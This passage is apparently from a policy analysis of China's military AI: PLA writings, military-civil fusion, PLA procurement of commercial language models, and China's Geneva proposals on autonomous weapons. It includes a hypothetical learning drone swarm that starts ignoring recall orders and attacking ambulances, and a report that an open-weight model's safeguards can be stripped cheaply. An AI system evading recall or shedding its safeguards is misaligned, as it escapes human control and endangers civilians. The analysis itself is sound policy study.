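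The writers' proposals are more informative, and they mostly favour the engineering reading. The writers CSET reviewed propose algorithms that learn from small samples to address the shortage of data, and networks that trust no user by default to counter cyberattacks. CSET chose the papers for their discussion of problems, but it mentions few calls for restraint. "At least one" expert explicitly urged caution in applying military AI, and another wanted restrictions because they doubted that it could be controlled.

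Takagi found an even more confident argument in *PLA Daily*. Horse manure covered London's streets in the early twentieth century, and the problem seemed insoluble until cars replaced horses. By this reasoning, AI will create new forms of war in which many of the old problems no longer matter. The analogy is odd for a military planner, since cars brought their own dangers. A writer who accepts this argument has little reason to wait until the present problems are solved.

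The evidence that PLA writers are really cautious comes mainly from their warnings about escalation and AGI. These warnings are harder to explain as a list of faults for engineers to fix, because better sensors and more data would not settle whether a government should let a machine fire or resolve Hinton's concerns. They also appear in Chinese, in publications for officers and defence experts, so they are less likely than a speech at the UN to be an attempt to impress foreigners. They show that some influential people in the PLA have thought about the danger, but not that the PLA would give anything up to avoid it.

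Evidence about the PLA's conduct could show caution, though some kinds would be much better than others. Testing rules would reveal little, because any competent army wants to test its weapons. CSET finds China's testing standards too weak, but notes that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation and that the tests are expensive and sometimes dangerous. It calls for standard data sets, dedicated sites, and trials of each component before the PLA links it to others. Wang and colleagues report that a PLA Army research institute has also published a framework for assessing the vulnerability of AI systems, but publishing a framework does not oblige anyone to use it. A much better sign of caution would be a rule that kept a weapon out of service because commanders could not reliably recall it, even though it had performed well in trials.

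Limits on delegation would be stronger evidence, because they slow a force down. The public versions are fairly loose principles rather than orders. The New Year's Eve article favoured a model in which "humans plan and AI executes", according to the Indian newspaper DT Next. Under that model, people would stay in charge of the plan but could leave much of the killing to machines.

The defence ministry has gone further, at least in English. On 11 March 2026 its spokesman, Jiang Bin, said that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control", according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). In the Chinese text of the ministry's bilingual release, Jiang says only that people must take the leading role in military uses of AI. A translator may have added the stricter promise, but it still reached foreign readers and not Chinese officers. Jiang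 was also answering a question about American use of AI against Venezuela and Iran, so he had an obvious reason to sound strict.

The best evidence would be a programme that the PLA was known to have cancelled because it was dangerous rather than late or expensive. Neither Takagi nor CSET describes such a case, or a binding PLA rule on what commanders may delegate to a machine. But they studied articles and were not looking for regulations or cancellations.

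In 2026 the public pressure has mostly been for faster adoption. *PLA Daily* argued that the war in Iran had brought AI-driven warfare to a "turning point" and urged the PLA to integrate AI more quickly (Liu, *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*). In July Xi called for more military use of AI and autonomous technology. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, head of the PLA's Army Engineering University, then proposed using AI to automate decisions in real time, in an article in *China Military Science*, a leading defence journal. The Ukrainian site Internetua (2026) reports both Xi's remarks and Zhu's article second-hand.

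*PLA Daily* has also treated soldiers' distrust as a problem to overcome. *Trung Quốc thừa nhận tình trạng binh sĩ không biết dùng*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper *Tiền Phong*, says that on 18 May 2026 *PLA Daily* criticized units that lacked confidence in their new equipment, much of it unmanned or intelligent, and stored it away like treasure. *PLA Daily* blamed poor training and told commanders to use the equipment boldly. Some of those soldiers may not have known how to operate it, but others may have had good reasons not to trust it, and a cautious army would want to find out whether they did.

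## Military-civil fusion and China's AI companies

Companies and universities that mostly serve civilians supply some of the PLA's AI. The Communist Party encourages this through military-civil fusion, its policy of joining civilian and military research, industry and procurement so that each can draw on the other. The policy matters for catastrophic risk because commercial companies develop China's best-known general-purpose AI models. If the PLA can take whatever those companies build, or have them build whatever it wants, their promises to develop AI safely may offer little protection.

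### How fusion works

Military-civil fusion is older than Xi Jinping's rule. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a CSET study by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), traces the policy to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the present name in 2007. Deng wanted the defence industry to help the civilian economy, whereas Xi also wants civilian technology to strengthen the PLA.

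In 2017 the Party created a central commission for military-civil fusion, chaired by Xi, to make ministries, provinces and the armed forces follow one plan. Governments offer subsidies and tax incentives to civilian firms that adapt their products for military use, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Some provinces also invest in companies directly.

The drone maker Sichuan Tengden is one of the first known companies outside the state sector to sell the PLA a complete military system, according to McFaul and colleagues. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute, who had helped design the J-10 fighter, founded the company in 2016, and two provincial-level governments invested heavily in it. Tengden then sold its TB-001 combat drone to the Rocket Force, which has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan.

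Universities take part through joint laboratories and research agreements. Shanghai Jiao Tong University has agreements with the state aircraft and shipbuilding groups, and Tsinghua University with two state missile and space groups.

The PLA used to buy its major weapons only from state firms, usually without competition. Reforms since 2013 have opened more of this work to other bidders. The PLA publishes a request, companies and universities bid, and the PLA publishes a notice naming the winner. Many suppliers don't need to be coerced, because military contracts can pay better than civilian ones and a company that does well may gain access to contracts that the PLA never advertises.

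But the state can compel these companies to cooperate. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The National Defence Mobilization Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian resources once the country mobilizes. Neither law mentions AI models, but both are broad enough to cover them. A company that objected could not expect a Chinese court to overrule the Party.

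Beijing now uses the term "military-civil fusion" less in public, after American officials made it notorious. CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), by Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai, describes how Vice President Mike Pence, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo and others in the first Trump administration used the term to justify a broad range of policies. In 2020, for example, Washington barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support fusion. Chinese officials have since preferred phrases such as "integrated national strategic system". McFaul and colleagues consider the reasons for the change unclear, though the obvious explanation is that the old label had become politically damaging. They see no change in the goals.

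### What the contracts show

The PLA's contract award notices are the best public evidence of who supplies it. McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024, which named 1,560 winning organizations. They studied the 338 that had won at least two contracts.

| Type of supplier | Organizations | Known contract value | Share of known value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
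| State-owned firms | 40 | $242.9 million | 63% | $747,340 |
| Firms reporting no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | 26% | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | 11% | $161,438 |

Firms that report no state ownership, which CSET calls "nontraditional vendors", won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. Two-thirds of these firms were founded after 2010. But state firms received most of the money, and eleven of the fifteen most successful suppliers were state firms or research institutions with links to the defence industry. The shares in the table are approximate because more than a fifth of the contracts have no published value.

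A firm that reports no state ownership may still have close ties to the state. iFlytek Digital was the most successful of these vendors, with 20 contracts. It was a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, and iFlytek executives were among its ultimate owners afterwards. iFlytek itself played a key role in state surveillance in Xinjiang and Tibet.

The sample also has large gaps. McFaul and colleagues did not categorize the organizations that had won only one contract, and they could not see classified purchases. The contracts with a known value total $535.5 million over two years, while China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its military. The number of notices did rise by 20%, from 1,039 between May and December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024 (the study gives 16%, which does not match its own counts).

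These contracts show little about how much the Party controls the most capable models. The private suppliers that the study profiles mostly sell drones, speech recognition, combat simulators and software for satellite images. A government could buy all of these without interfering with a company like DeepSeek.

Some of the university contracts may make the PLA's AI safer, so a civilian contract is not necessarily a sign of recklessness. Beijing Jiao Tong University won a contract to analyse uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error. McFaul and colleagues think the purpose was probably to assess how robust certain systems are. Tsinghua, home of the centre that compiled the glossary of AI risks, won seven contracts, including one for software that generates virtual targets and might help test how drones aim.

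### Commercial models in military use

The evidence on general models is more recent. In February 2025 Norinco, a state arms maker, unveiled the P60, a self-driving military support vehicle that uses DeepSeek's AI. Reuters later reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records. Its report, as published by The Jerusalem Post, cited a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that referred to DeepSeek and one that named Alibaba's Qwen models.

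IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes more such notices, found by two committees of the US House of Representatives. In October 2024 the PLA wanted Zhipu's GLM models for a military office network. In January 2026 it sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" that would support development with Qwen and DeepSeek. In May it wanted DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax's models on a network with no internet access, to write software and build AI agents. In July it specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a training site for computer attack and defence, and wanted it to support "intelligent attack". Another notice that month concerned medical records.

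All of these are records of what the PLA wanted to buy. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek, and Reuters could not establish whether all the products it read about existed.

The notices also don't show that the developers helped. These companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download a model and run it privately. Airbnb, the American rental company, told the committees that it runs customized Qwen models on servers in the United States and has never paid a Chinese developer or signed an agreement with one. The PLA could get Qwen the same way, so a tender that names Qwen is poor evidence that Alibaba cooperated.

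Chinese military research has also drawn on an American company's AI. In June 2024 six Chinese researchers, some from two institutes under the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, described ChatBIT, a military chatbot they had built from Meta's openly released model Llama 2. According to a Reuters report in Taipei Times (2024), they trained it further on 100,000 records of military dialogue so that it could process intelligence and answer questions for commanders. They hoped to extend it to strategic planning and command decisions. They claimed that it outperformed some models that were about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they had measured this or say whether ChatBIT had entered service.

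Meta's terms forbid military use, and the company called any PLA use of its models unauthorized, so ChatBIT does not show that Meta works for the PLA.

Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, played down ChatBIT, calling its 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens, or fragments of text, used to train most such models. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers were adapting Llama 2, which Meta had already trained on that scale. But Llama 2 was almost a year old by then and well behind the best models, so ChatBIT is better evidence of PLA researchers' aims than of their abilities.

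Research papers often give details that tenders leave out. Baptista describes more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on distillation, which means training a smaller model on a strong model's answers. In one, researchers from PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyber warfare, considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. So they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarize software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. Researchers can also exaggerate their results in papers. A team at Xi'an Technological University claimed that its DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners, but Reuters could not verify this.

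The claim that Chinese developers knowingly help the PLA rests mainly on assertions by American officials. Reuters quoted an unnamed State Department spokesperson as saying that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, but its report contains no evidence that the support was willing. The two House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed. Their full report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) has a classified annex, so they may know more than they published.

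In a letter, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China through infrastructure tied to a Chinese military company. Even if true, this would not show that the PLA directs how DeepSeek builds its models.

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* summarizes a September 2026 report by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Anthropic alleged that a Claude user wrote roughly 16 software modules for electronic warfare and attacks on air defences, and that one scenario contained twelve targets in Taiwan. It linked the user to Chinese research institutions, including the Academy of Military Sciences, but did not say outright that the PLA had used Claude. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, and its allegations rely on account data that outsiders cannot check.

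DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer Reuters' questions about military use. In November 2025, Alibaba denied helping the PLA after the *Financial Times* reported on a White House memo that accused it of doing so. Moonshot denies a different charge, that it built its Kimi K3 model by distilling American models, and the Chinese government calls such complaints AI "hegemonism". A company's silence is not very informative, because no Chinese company would gain much by announcing that it refuses to help its country's army.

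### Would a safety commitment survive?

Zhipu's case shows how military-civil fusion could undermine a company's safety commitments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu joined American companies in promising not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep severe risks below thresholds set in advance. Eight months later, the United States put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organizations, for allegedly helping the PLA modernize. If the PLA asked Zhipu for a model whose risks exceeded those thresholds, the company would have to choose between keeping a voluntary promise and obeying a ruling party whose demands are backed by law.

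Zhipu's safety promise would probably not survive pressure from the PLA. CNAS (2026) studied Zhipu and six other Chinese developers, and The Washington Times (2026) quotes its warning about "state instrumentalization", in which the Party directly wields their AI systems. The warning is reasonable even if the Party rarely does this today, because a safety promise matters most in a crisis, which is also when the PLA would have most reason to want it broken.

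Kania and Laskai's work weakens stronger versions of this argument. In a summary for Defense One (2021), they accept that Chinese companies have several times acquired sensitive technology and secretly passed it to the military, but they object to officials who treat fusion as proof of guilt. The first Trump administration, for example, tried to ban TikTok partly for being an "active" participant in fusion, with little evidence that it had harmed national security. But Kania (2023) also told a congressional commission, in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, that fusion was a "consequential component" of Beijing's plan to overtake the United States. Lee (2025), in *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy*, likewise credits it with speeding up the PLA's modernization.

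Fusion also works less smoothly than the argument assumes. McFaul and colleagues find that newer firms still face high barriers and that state firms remain sheltered from competition for major weapons. If the Party can summon the best work of every Chinese laboratory, it is also odd that the military researchers used Llama, GPT-3.5 and Claude. This may partly be because Chinese models were weaker when some of the work began, and Tom's Hardware guesses that Claude was better or more convenient for some tasks. But the researchers seem to have used whatever was easiest to get, much as researchers elsewhere do. Their habits show how fusion works in ordinary times, but not what the Party could demand in an emergency.

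The United States also wants commercial AI for its armed forces. The Decoder likens some of the PLA's methods to Replicator, a Pentagon programme to field large numbers of cheap autonomous systems quickly. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and contractors within days of the news about ChatBIT.

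In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow every lawful use of Claude. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. It then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

The US government, like China's, might try to override a company's safety limits. The main difference is that Anthropic could refuse in public and go to court, whereas if DeepSeek refused the PLA something, outsiders might never hear of it and DeepSeek would probably lose. This is a good reason to trust Chinese companies' commitments less than American ones, but it is weak evidence that China's leaders worry less about catastrophe. If Beijing's wish to use commercial models showed indifference to catastrophe,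 Washington's would too, and some critics of the Pentagon think it does.

Another problem with the inference is that a Party that can order Zhipu to build a dangerous model can also order it to stop, probably faster than an American president could stop an American company. Leaders would want that power whether they feared losing control of AI or had never thought about it. The existence of military-civil fusion is therefore weak evidence either way, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

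How the Party uses its power is better evidence of China's attitude to catastrophic AI risk. The House committees report that in September 2026 an American developer tested Zhipu's newest model and found that it could build complete cyberattack tools by itself. The committees put it at about the level of Mythos Preview, an American model deemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Zhipu had published the model's weights, and the committees say anyone can remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

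If the Party controls every laboratory as tightly as the fusion argument assumes, it chose to let Zhipu release the model, knowing that criminals and foreign armies would get it too. That would be real evidence that China's leaders tolerate a high risk of misuse, but weaker evidence of their attitude to loss of control. If the Party's control is looser, the release is mostly evidence about Zhipu. Critics can't assume tight control when they discuss the PLA and then ignore what it would imply about the Party's other choices. The committees also mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, which could reflect caution or a wish to keep the best models for China.

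Evidence of indifference would be much stronger if the Chinese government had ordered a company to drop a safety limit at the PLA's request, and government support for a company that had refused the PLA on safety grounds would be strong evidence of concern. The procurement notices and papers describe no case of either kind.

Fusion matters more for verification. If China and the United States agreed to keep AI above some level of capability out of their weapons, inspectors would have to watch far more than a few arms factories, since public notices alone name 1,560 Chinese suppliers, including leading civilian universities. They would also struggle to detect a downloaded model that the PLA was running on a closed network. Even if a developer kept a promise never to sell to the PLA, the PLA could still download any model it published. A promise not to train or publish a dangerous model would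 do more, because it would keep the model from everyone, but the Party could override that promise too. Any agreement would therefore need a commitment from the Chinese state itself, and a way for outsiders to check it without relying on the companies' word.

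## China's Geneva proposal to ban the use of some autonomous weapons

On 13 April 2018, the last day of a week of talks in Geneva, China called for a CCW protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organizations that wants to outlaw such weapons altogether, added China to its list of supporters, which grew to 26 states that week. The campaign also asked the Chinese delegation what the ban would cover, and announced the same day that China had confirmed it was "limited to use only". *Report on Activities*, the campaign's record of the meeting, adds that China did not support banning development or production (Wareham, 2018).

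China was the only permanent member of the UN Security Council to support any kind of ban on autonomous weapons. The other four, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, all rejected any negotiation of new law on the subject.

Kania set this announcement beside an air force notice, published the same day, that publicized a drone-swarm contest. The ban China had proposed would have allowed the contest, because building and testing a swarm is development rather than use. Although the notice looks damning, it confirms what China told the campaigners and does not show that China would have broken the ban. That would depend on whether the PLA used such a swarm in war and whether China counted it as "fully autonomous".

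### The papers of 2016 and 2018

In December 2016, China had already supported a binding protocol "on issues related to the use of LAWS", similar to the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers. In the *Position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016), the delegation doubted that an autonomous weapon could tell a soldier from a civilian, denied that it could judge proportionality, which means weighing the expected harm to civilians against the military gain, and expected difficulty in holding anyone accountable. The delegation argued that national legal reviews of new weapons would not solve these problems, because the reviews differ from state to state and their findings are not binding.

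So China was not retreating in 2018 when it limited its proposed ban to use. But the 2016 paper also contains an argument for a wider ban, since China warned there that "the development and use of LAWS" would lower the threshold and cost of war and make wars more frequent. If development contributes to that danger, banning only use would leave part of it in place.

According to Kania, China's next paper, from April 2018, did not repeat the earlier support for a protocol and merely stressed "full consideration" of how general legal norms apply to these weapons. It also opposed any "prejudged outcome" that might impede the development of AI. But a few days later the Chinese delegation called for a protocol.

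Kania describes this record as "strategic ambiguity" with an "apparent preference for optionality". By supporting only a narrow ban, China could side with the states that want a ban and still build the weapons. She suggests that Beijing may also hope to pressure the United States and other democracies, where public opinion about "killer robots" has more influence on the armed forces.

This reading fits the facts, but so do others, and Kania does not claim to know which is correct. Different officials may have written the paper and the speech, or the delegation may have received new instructions during the week.

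She also gives reasons to think China might have meant part of what it said. PLA command culture is highly centralized, and officers hesitate to give discretion even to people. She therefore thought it unlikely that the PLA would use fully autonomous weapons on a battlefield. Since Mao's death, China has also accepted some arms control treaties that limited its own forces. Its record on cyber weapons is less encouraging. In 2017 it reportedly rejected the final report of a UN group on information security, and it went on developing offensive cyber capabilities while it denounced American ones.

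An army that dislikes weapons it cannot control could sincerely promise not to use them, but it would give up very little by doing so, so the promise would also be easy to make insincerely.

### The five characteristics

In December 2021 China presented a position paper on military AI in general. According to the South China Morning Post, China said it opposed using AI to seek "absolute military superiority", and its envoy asked for more oversight to stop military AI from spreading. The paper's stated aims included preventing an arms race and maintaining strategic stability.

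China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which it circulated that July, is much more specific. China proposed dividing autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states would prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they would regulate. It named five basic characteristics of an unacceptable weapon:

- **Lethality:** the weapon carries a sufficient lethal payload and has the means to deliver it.
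- **Autonomy:** no human intervenes or has control "during the entire process of executing a task".
- **Impossibility of termination:** once the operation has started, nobody has any way to end it.
- **Indiscriminate killing:** the device kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- **Evolution:** the device learns by itself from its environment and expands its abilities beyond human expectations.

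China had listed almost the same five characteristics in April 2018, but used them then to define LAWS as a whole, so a weapon that lacked any one of them fell outside the talks. Under the 2022 scheme, the same weapon may still need regulation. Critics of the five characteristics tend to overlook this improvement.

Almost any armed drone would meet the lethality condition. The autonomy condition is much harder to meet because it rules out human intervention during the "entire process". Somebody has to launch a weapon and usually chooses where it will search. If that counts as human intervention, hardly any weapon is autonomous in China's sense. China seems to have recognized the difficulty, since it encouraged "more specific evaluation criteria" for both autonomy and evolution.

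The termination condition exempts any weapon with a working off switch. China did not say whether the condition also exempts a weapon whose off switch the enemy has jammed.

The requirement that a weapon kill indiscriminately narrows the proposed ban the most. The laws of war already require armies to direct attacks only at specific military objectives, so using a weapon that kills regardless of its target is already illegal. Few states would want such a weapon anyway, because it might attack the army that launched it. A ban that applies only to these weapons would therefore require states to give up little.

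Whether a weapon meets the evolution condition depends on whose expectations count. An engineer who designs a drone to learn expects it to change, though she may not know how. If she predicts that it will discover new tactics and it does, it is unclear whether the drone has exceeded human expectations.

The more natural reading of China's proposal is that it would ban only weapons with all five characteristics, and most readers have understood it this way. China called the five the "basic characteristics" of unacceptable weapons, which suggests that every unacceptable weapon has them. But the wording doesn't strictly require this reading. China wrote that weapons with "all of the five" clearly pose significant humanitarian risks and that states could work towards a treaty to prohibit them, but it didn't say whether weapons with only four could also be prohibited.

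China left the list open by writing that the characteristics "should include but not limited to" these five. If a weapon must have every characteristic on the list to be banned, adding a sixth can only make the banned class smaller, by exempting weapons that lack it. If each characteristic is instead a separate warning sign, a longer list could cover more weapons. A Chinese diplomat could defend either interpretation later. But the phrase may just be careless drafting, since the version that China (2022) circulated in July is labelled "Unofficial Translation".

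China also wrote in the paper that countries "need to enhance self-restraint on research and development activities", which does not fit well with the idea that it cares only about use. It did not explain what countries should refrain from doing. It then asked for human-machine interaction throughout a weapon's life cycle and proper training for the people who develop and use it, and let each country choose its own measures according to its "national situation". The call for self-restraint therefore commits China to very little, though a government that wanted no discussion of development at all could easily have left it out.

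The 2022 paper refers to an instrument to prohibit "such weapons systems", and it also does not repeat that the ban would cover only use. The evidence that China would still allow development comes from its 2018 answer to the campaigners and its choice of the blinding laser protocol as a model.

Two items on the list closely resemble loss of control. Together they describe a machine that nobody can stop and that has grown beyond what people expected, which is roughly what AI safety researchers fear. Chinese diplomats had this idea in mind by April 2018, although they applied it to weapons and not to general AI. But they made it part of the definition, so the ban would perversely allow a weapon that is likely to escape control until it has already done so.

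### Three invented weapons

Three imaginary weapons show how the scheme would work. The first is a loitering munition, a small drone that carries an explosive charge and circles over an area until it finds a target. It recognizes tanks and attacks them without needing approval, but an operator watches and can call off the attack. The second is a drone that flies to an area, searches for radar signals and destroys their source. It has no radio receiver, so nobody can recall it. The third is a swarm of armed drones that share what they learn about enemy camouflage and change their tactics during a battle. No operator supervises the swarm, but its commander can recall it.

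| Characteristic | Munition with an abort link | Radar-hunting drone | Learning swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human control throughout the task | No | Yes, unless choosing the area counts | Yes, unless the recall order counts |
| Impossible to terminate | No | Yes | No |
| Indiscriminate killing | No | No | No |
| Evolution beyond expectations | No | No | Possibly |
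| "Unacceptable" if all five are necessary | No | No | No |
| Can people suspend it at any time? | Yes, while the link works | No | Yes, while it obeys |

None of the three is "unacceptable". The munition is the easiest case, because China's rules for acceptable weapons allow "a high degree of autonomy" as long as the weapon stays under human control, people can suspend it at any time, and it complies with the laws of war. The munition can meet these conditions until an enemy jams its link. After that, nobody can suspend it unless its designers have programmed it to land or destroy itself when it loses contact. An army that took China's rule seriously would require such a safeguard.

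The radar-hunting drone has at most three of the five characteristics, because it kills people only if they are near the radar and it does not learn. China's ban would not cover it. But the drone also breaks China's rule for acceptable weapons, because nobody can suspend it after launch. It therefore fits neither of the two categories China proposed, unacceptable and acceptable weapons.

The gap matters because an air force might well want a drone that nobody can jam. China could close the gap by treating the rule on suspension as binding, which would make the drone illegal. Or it could leave every weapon outside the ban to each state's own regulations. The 2022 paper doesn't settle the question, but its deference to national measures suggests the second, weaker interpretation.

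The rule on suspension is better evidence of caution than the ban, because obeying it would deprive the PLA of some effective weapons. But a rule published on its own in a Geneva working paper shows only that Chinese diplomats were willing to endorse the principle.

The swarm comes closest to the danger that worries AI safety researchers, but the ban would not cover it. Suppose that on the third day of fighting it learns that ambulances often lead to enemy troops and starts attacking the ambulances, or learns that drones which return to base are less likely to destroy targets and starts ignoring the recall order. It might then acquire the missing characteristics one after another. The commander could not have known this at launch, when deciding whether using the swarm was legal. A ban on use therefore offers little protection against a weapon that becomes unacceptable only after launch. The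 swarm's developers might have discovered the problem in tests, so some rules would have to apply to development.

### Why the ban stops at use

The most obvious defence of China's position is that the CCW has banned the use of a weapon before without banning its development. Article 1 of the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, adopted in 1995, forbids states to use lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness or to transfer them to anyone. It does not forbid development, production or stockpiling. China named this protocol as its model in 2016, before the campaigners asked it anything, and again in 2022.

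The precedent makes the use-only limit much less suspicious. A diplomat who wanted a serious treaty on autonomous weapons might well start from the last comparable treaty the same forum had produced. But if China meant "use only" literally, its proposal was weaker than that treaty, because it would have let states sell the weapons to others. China's call in 2021 for measures against proliferation suggests that it may not have meant the phrase literally.

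The humanitarian movement has also framed prohibitions around use. In a working paper for the August 2026 session, the ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, particularly defended a draft paragraph that would prohibit the use of certain LAWS. The Red Cross is not indifferent to autonomous weapons, so framing a ban around use does not by itself show indifference.

Another defence of banning only use is that a ban on development would be hard to verify. An inspector can measure a drone's warhead, but autonomy is mostly software, and an update could let an aircraft that needed an operator's approval one day attack on its own the next. Much of the technology that lets a drone recognize a vehicle also has civilian uses, so a ban on developing it could restrict much of ordinary industry.

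A ban on use is also difficult to verify, so this argument explains less than it seems to. An attack leaves wreckage and perhaps witnesses, but these usually won't show whether a person approved the strike. A state that worried mainly about verification would have reason to doubt both bans. A simpler explanation is that China wants to develop these weapons, or at least to have them ready if an opponent uses them first.

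Either motive is compatible with concern about the risks. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 likewise banned the use of chemical weapons but not their production, and many states went on making them for decades, partly to deter others. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which also banned development and stockpiling and set up an inspectorate, did not open for signature until 1993. Bans on use can restrain states, but a state with a full arsenal can abandon such a ban quickly in a crisis.

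The distinction between use and development would matter more for highly capable general AI than for drones. A drone is dangerous mainly when someone sends it into battle, whereas a general system that can deceive its operators or copy itself might cause harm during training or testing. A government that restricted only the use of such systems would miss much of the danger. China's papers on autonomous weapons are not about general AI, so they are not evidence that it would do so.

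### Mako's criticism and the replies

The fullest recent criticism of the five characteristics is a March 2026 analysis for the Lieber Institute by Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with the Cambridge Central Asia Forum. He calls China's stance "undeniably comfortable" and argues that banning only weapons with all five characteristics would exclude a wide range of autonomous weapons, including many that China is developing. Using some of these weapons might still break the laws of war, for example if they failed to tell civilians from fighters in a crowded street.

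Mako also worries that if a system acts almost entirely by itself under what China calls "appropriate" human involvement, it becomes harder to say which commander should answer for an unlawful killing. China is a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and Article 36 requires it to review the legality of new weapons. Mako finds that China reveals very little about these reviews.

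China's own papers support this criticism better than Mako seems to notice. In 2016 China argued that national reviews could not deal with the problems of autonomous weapons because they varied so much and had no binding force. In 2022 it moved towards that kind of arrangement, proposing that each country choose its own measures for every weapon outside the ban.

But Mako makes China's position sound more familiar than it is by writing that China has consistently demanded "Meaningful Human Control". In 2016 China dismissed that phrase, along with "human judgement", as too vague to replace a strict definition. The 2022 paper uses "human control" without the word "meaningful". Mako also says little about the requirement that people be able to suspend acceptable weapons at any time, which is stricter than a general duty of "appropriate" involvement.

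*China's position on autonomous weapons*, a study based partly on interviews with Chinese delegates to the GGE, reports that Chinese officials don't consider the definition narrow, because they think technology is advancing so quickly that weapons without any human involvement could arrive soon. They may well be sincere, and their view has become more plausible in the eight years since 2018. But it answers only part of the objection. Better technology will probably make weapons more autonomous and more able to learn, but armies will still want them to hit the right targets. The requirements that a weapon be impossible to stop and indiscriminate would still exclude most of them.

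Other states also want room for autonomy. Mako himself writes that China's approach resembles that of other major powers, which share little about the weapons they are building. Smaller states have similar interests. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) is a machine-made transcript of the GGE's meeting on 31 August 2026, and its exact wording may be unreliable. It records that Algeria, speaking for the African states, supported prohibitions but did not want them to constrain lawful development and acquisition for legitimate defence. Turkey objected to rules that might hamper systems that need some autonomy to finish a mission or defend themselves when an enemy disrupts their communications.

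We can therefore learn little from the narrow definition about how China differs from other military powers. But it does make the 2018 proposal less convincing as proof of Chinese caution, because a government with no worries about AI could have made the same proposal, gained some goodwill from the campaigners, and given up nothing it wanted. CNAS went further and treated the narrowness as a sign of insincerity. That is possible, but governments often propose bans that suit their own forces, and they can do so sincerely.

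### A treaty "when the conditions are mature"

China still says it supports a treaty. In October 2025 its Ministry of Foreign Affairs told the UN that China backs negotiations on a legally binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", and that states should first reach consensus on how to characterize the weapons and what to regulate. Mako quotes a 2024 Chinese statement with nearly the same condition, "when conditions are ripe".

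The condition is not entirely new, since China called the definition a "precondition" for discussing other aspects in 2016. But in April 2018 it had said it wanted to "negotiate and conclude" a protocol. Supporting a treaty only after everyone agrees on a definition commits China to very little, because the forum works by consensus and China can block that agreement itself.

China's *Working paper* (2025), which it submitted to the CCW's annual meeting that November, says even less. China called the CCW the most appropriate forum for discussing LAWS and hoped for "substantive progress as soon as possible", but did not mention a ban, a treaty on LAWS or the five characteristics. This omission alone does not show that China has dropped its proposal, because the paper covers the whole convention, with a long passage on clearing landmines, and Mako found the five-part threshold unchanged in China's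 contributions to the GGE that year.

Meanwhile the GGE had been working towards a different definition, based on what a weapon does. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that its chair revised after each round of talks, describes a LAWS as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Under this definition, a weapon doesn't have to be unstoppable, indiscriminate or able to learn. All three of the invented weapons would probably count, though that would not make them illegal. The draft sets out prohibitions in later paragraphs.

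China accepted the general structure of this definition at the meeting on 31 August 2026. It warned that too narrow a scope would create loopholes and too broad a scope would hold back technology. It then asked for two changes that would both have narrowed the definition.

The first concerned a sentence in the draft under which a weapon could still be a LAWS even if a person had programmed it with a set of potential targets. China called the sentence vague, said it might cover missiles, and wanted to delete it. Pakistan considered it central to the paragraph. Pakistan worried most about weapons that someone sends over a wide area with a general description of a target, and which then select what to strike and when. Without the sentence, a state could argue that writing the description was enough human intervention.

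China may have had an innocent reason for wanting to exclude missiles. Many missiles already in service cannot be recalled after launch, so they would fail China's own rule on suspension if they counted as autonomous weapons. But deleting the sentence would also have cast doubt on the status of many other weapons, including the loitering munition in the first example.

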